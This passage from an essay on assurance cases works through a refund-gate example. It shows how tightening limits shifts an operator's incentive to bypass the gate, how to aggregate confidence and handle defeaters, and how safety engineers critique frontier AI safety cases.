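A change to the proof can also change the incentives, although the table of improvements treats each term as separate. A tighter limit sends more claims to reviewers, which increases what the operator saves by avoiding the gate. Suppose there are 300 claims a month, each for £200. The next table applies the logit rule to the operator, keeps the other parties' share of q at 2%, and leaves the deposit and inspections unchanged.

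| Ceiling | Gain from a bypass | Safety margin | q | Bound on expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £5,500 | £3,000 | 6.7% | £33,000 |
| £10,000 | £5,000 | £3,500 | 4.9% | £30,700 |
| £15,000 | £4,500 | £4,000 | 3.8% | £31,200 |
| £20,000 | £4,000 | £4,500 | 3.1% | £33,400 |

Halving the ceiling to £5,000 raises the bound here by more than £2,000, although it seemed to save £5,000. If the shops also increased the deposit by £2,000, the margin would return to £3,500 and the bound would fall to about £25,700. Anyone who tightens a limit should therefore also recalculate the compliance condition.

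The proof and the incentive analysis can also fail together. If the inspector looks for bypasses in the gate's own ledger, a fault that drops entries from the ledger both makes the proof inapplicable and hides departures. If the fault occurs in 0.5% of months, and the operator always learns of it and exploits it, q rises from 5% to about 5.5%, which adds £1,900 to the bound. An analyst who assumed independence would put the chance of a ledger fault and a departure in the same month at 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 200.

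The combined bound remains valid in this case only if q includes the departures that technical failures make more tempting. It would be better for the inspector to use the payment provider's statements, which the gate's ledger cannot corrupt. Even then, the two records could share a flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume that separately developed systems fail independently, and that it is very hard to measure how much such diversity helps.

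### How confident to be in the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident people can be in that assessment. The £31,000 bound concerns only the first, and would be the same whether the 5% came from years of records or from one meeting. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that people can rarely state a safety claim with certainty, and that expert judgement will continue to play an important part. One simple way to include such doubt is to average over the possible values of q. If the analyst is 90% confident that q is 5% and thinks it could otherwise be 30%, the value to use is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, and the bound rises to £41,000.

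Small doubts about the steps in a safety case add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one fragment of a published template on cyber misuse. The fragment claims that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on three claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five, and the company then takes the model offline within one more. Four further conditions connect these claims to the evidence and to the conclusion.

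Confidence in these seven components can be combined in two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities and requires the components to be independent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the total chance of failure from 1, which gives a lower limit on overall confidence even when the failures are related. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three claims, and some doubt about the other conditions, the product was about 20% and the sum-of-doubts lower limit was zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each component would need about 99.3% confidence. The refund case is about as demanding, since it allows a total of six percentage points of doubt across seven technical and behavioural premises.

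Barrett and colleagues also point out that their three claims are not really independent, because the same budget and people may support all of them. The methods can also make a thorough case appear weaker than a careless one, because the thorough case lists more premises, each with some doubt. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method that uses the way authors divide claims into parts.

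Testing can increase confidence in software more than in an operator's behaviour. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and it then runs for n hours without a failure, they can expect about another 10n hours without one. A rise in the price of reviewing claims does not introduce new faults into a program, but it may lead an operator to start behaving dishonestly. A year of honest behaviour when the gain from dishonesty was £5,000 is therefore weak evidence of what the operator will do in a January when the gain is £9,000.

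### Recording objections

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a refund that the gate never signed. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the operator's staff told the inspector which payments the shops had planted, the inspector's perfect score would no longer count as evidence.

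In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a company has tested its emergency procedure successfully, but evidence that it might not follow the procedure in a real emergency undercuts the test. Assessing a claim about the company's behaviour would mean estimating how much it would lose by following the procedure and how much by waiting.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a search for defeaters as part of the case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. Until somebody resolves a defeater or the parties accept it as a remaining risk, the claim it challenges is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on that one. Some practitioners also report the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found, such as 9 out of 10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this score does not specify how much confidence should rise with each defeater resolved.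 The unresolved tenth could be as minor as a spelling mistake in a contract or as serious as a forgotten password that lets the operator make payments directly.

Barrett and colleagues suggest deciding which defeaters to investigate first by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to settle. The combined bound lets us express the damage in pounds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an old server still holds the payment credentials, which would raise q by ten percentage points and the bound by £40,000. The expected increase is £8,000, and checking takes a day. A bug in the proof checker might have a 0.1% chance of causing a £100,000 loss, so the expected loss is £100, and checking could take months.

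People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of criticism: by the team, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. They compare the process to a trial, where each lawyer argues one side. In one case, an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. *Assurance 2.0* adds a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. For the refund operator, someone could write the memo a finance director would use to justify bypassing the gate. If the memo is persuasive, the incentives need more work.

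### Keeping the case up to date

The premises can change at any time after the service starts. The developer may update the model, the provider may revise its terms, or reviewers may get a pay rise. Lee and colleagues describe three software tools for managing such changes. A builder adds new test and monitoring results to the case, a validator lets a regulator or another independent party check it, and a registry keeps the approved versions so that auditors can compare them.

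Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, goes further by storing claims as machine-readable records. Each record contains a property, a description, a way of measuring it, the measured value, the conditions under which it applies, and a link to the evidence with a digital fingerprint of the component tested. Rules determine what happens to the records when engineers change or combine components. For example, a dataset may have a record that it contains no personal information. After training, that yes-or-no record becomes a score for how well the model resists attempts to discover its training data. A prototype blocked the release of a system that did not meet a preset policy.

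The rules for combining records need care. Zhao suggests that two models that vote together could get the lower of their two robustness scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.6. The same rule would be wrong for two premises that must both hold. If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that both hold could be as low as 0.4.

Behavioural claims could use the same kind of record. A record could contain the value of last month's claims and expire if it exceeded £95,000, above which the compliance condition no longer holds. But the operator may control the software that is supposed to stop the service, and would lose revenue if the service stopped. A safer option would be for the payment provider to reduce the account's limit automatically when a record expires. This would require a behavioural claim about the provider too, but that claim would probably be easier to support because the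 provider gains little from the operator's savings.

### What safety engineers object to

Specialists in safety assurance have criticised work on AI safety cases for leaving out much of what makes safety cases useful. Bloomfield and Rushby find only three of the eight steps of traditional safety engineering in guaranteed safe AI: a description of the environment, safety requirements and verification. The missing steps include hazard analysis, the check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and the safety case itself, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone of all. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

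Feakins and colleagues similarly criticize frontier AI developers, who tend to begin with a short list of catastrophic capabilities. A safety engineer would begin by asking what could cause harm, keep a log of the answers throughout the system's life, and name an owner for each remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues think that neglect of this process explains some of the hostility to safety cases within AI safety. Greenblatt, for example, has argued that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

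One defence of the AI work is that its subject is different. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that hazard analysis is hard for a general-purpose model when nobody knows where people will use it. This partly excuses the developer of such a model, but not the refund operator, who knows exactly what the service does and for whom.

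A hazard analysis would improve the refund case. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that safety measures introduce hazards of their own, so engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft must also ask what happens when it fails. The gate could break down and block every refund in the week after Christmas. Its ledger contains customers' names and purchases, which a thief might want more than the refunds. The £31,000 figure includes neither harm, and proving the monthly limit would not reveal them. Each needs an entry in the hazard log, an owner, and probably a branch of the tree.

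Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods can cope with large neural networks. The gate avoids this problem because its proof does not cover what happens inside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI with simpler guards that engineers can check thoroughly, so they object to the missing steps rather than to this use of proof. They also warn that many failures come from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, so that every component works correctly but the whole still causes harm. Including the operator, the reviewers and the inspector in the tree partly addresses this. Feakins and colleagues would probably welcome it, since they argue that a more capable AI system needs a safer organisation around it.

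Habli and colleagues offer a wider structure, the BIG argument. The letters stand for balanced, meaning that safety does not come unjustifiably at the expense of values such as fairness; integrated, meaning that technical and social claims inform each other; and grounded, meaning that the case follows established safety practice. It has four connected parts. In the refund case, they could contain the following:

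- The ethics argument would ask whether honest shoppers should have to wait because fraudsters have used up the month's money.
- The system safety argument would contain the gate, the reviewers and the behavioural claims.
- An argument about purpose-specific models would cover any program trained to recognise false claims.
- An argument about the general-purpose model would use whatever evidence the developer supplies.

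Behavioural claims fit easily into the system safety argument, which already covers human oversight and other controls, although none of the four parts is devoted to incentives.

### Published cases

As of December 2026, no published safety case appears to combine a formal guarantee with a full analysis of the incentives behind its premises. Ciliberto and colleagues come closest on the proof side, with a tree that names the responsible parties. The closest work on incentives is Chen's insurance contract design, but it is not a safety case, and it assumes the detection probabilities that a safety case would have to support with evidence.

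Other work covers one half of this argument. Kim and colleagues criticise existing safety frameworks for overlooking the incentives that affect how people collect data, evaluate models and deploy them. They propose ways to allocate inspections but offer no proof about a system's behaviour. The debate-based sketch from the UK AI Security Institute relies on an equilibrium, but the players are AI systems in training. For AI safety cases, Lee and colleagues list five types of argument and seven families of evidence, one of which is formal methods. Neither list includes incentives, although a game like the operator's could count as model-based evidence.
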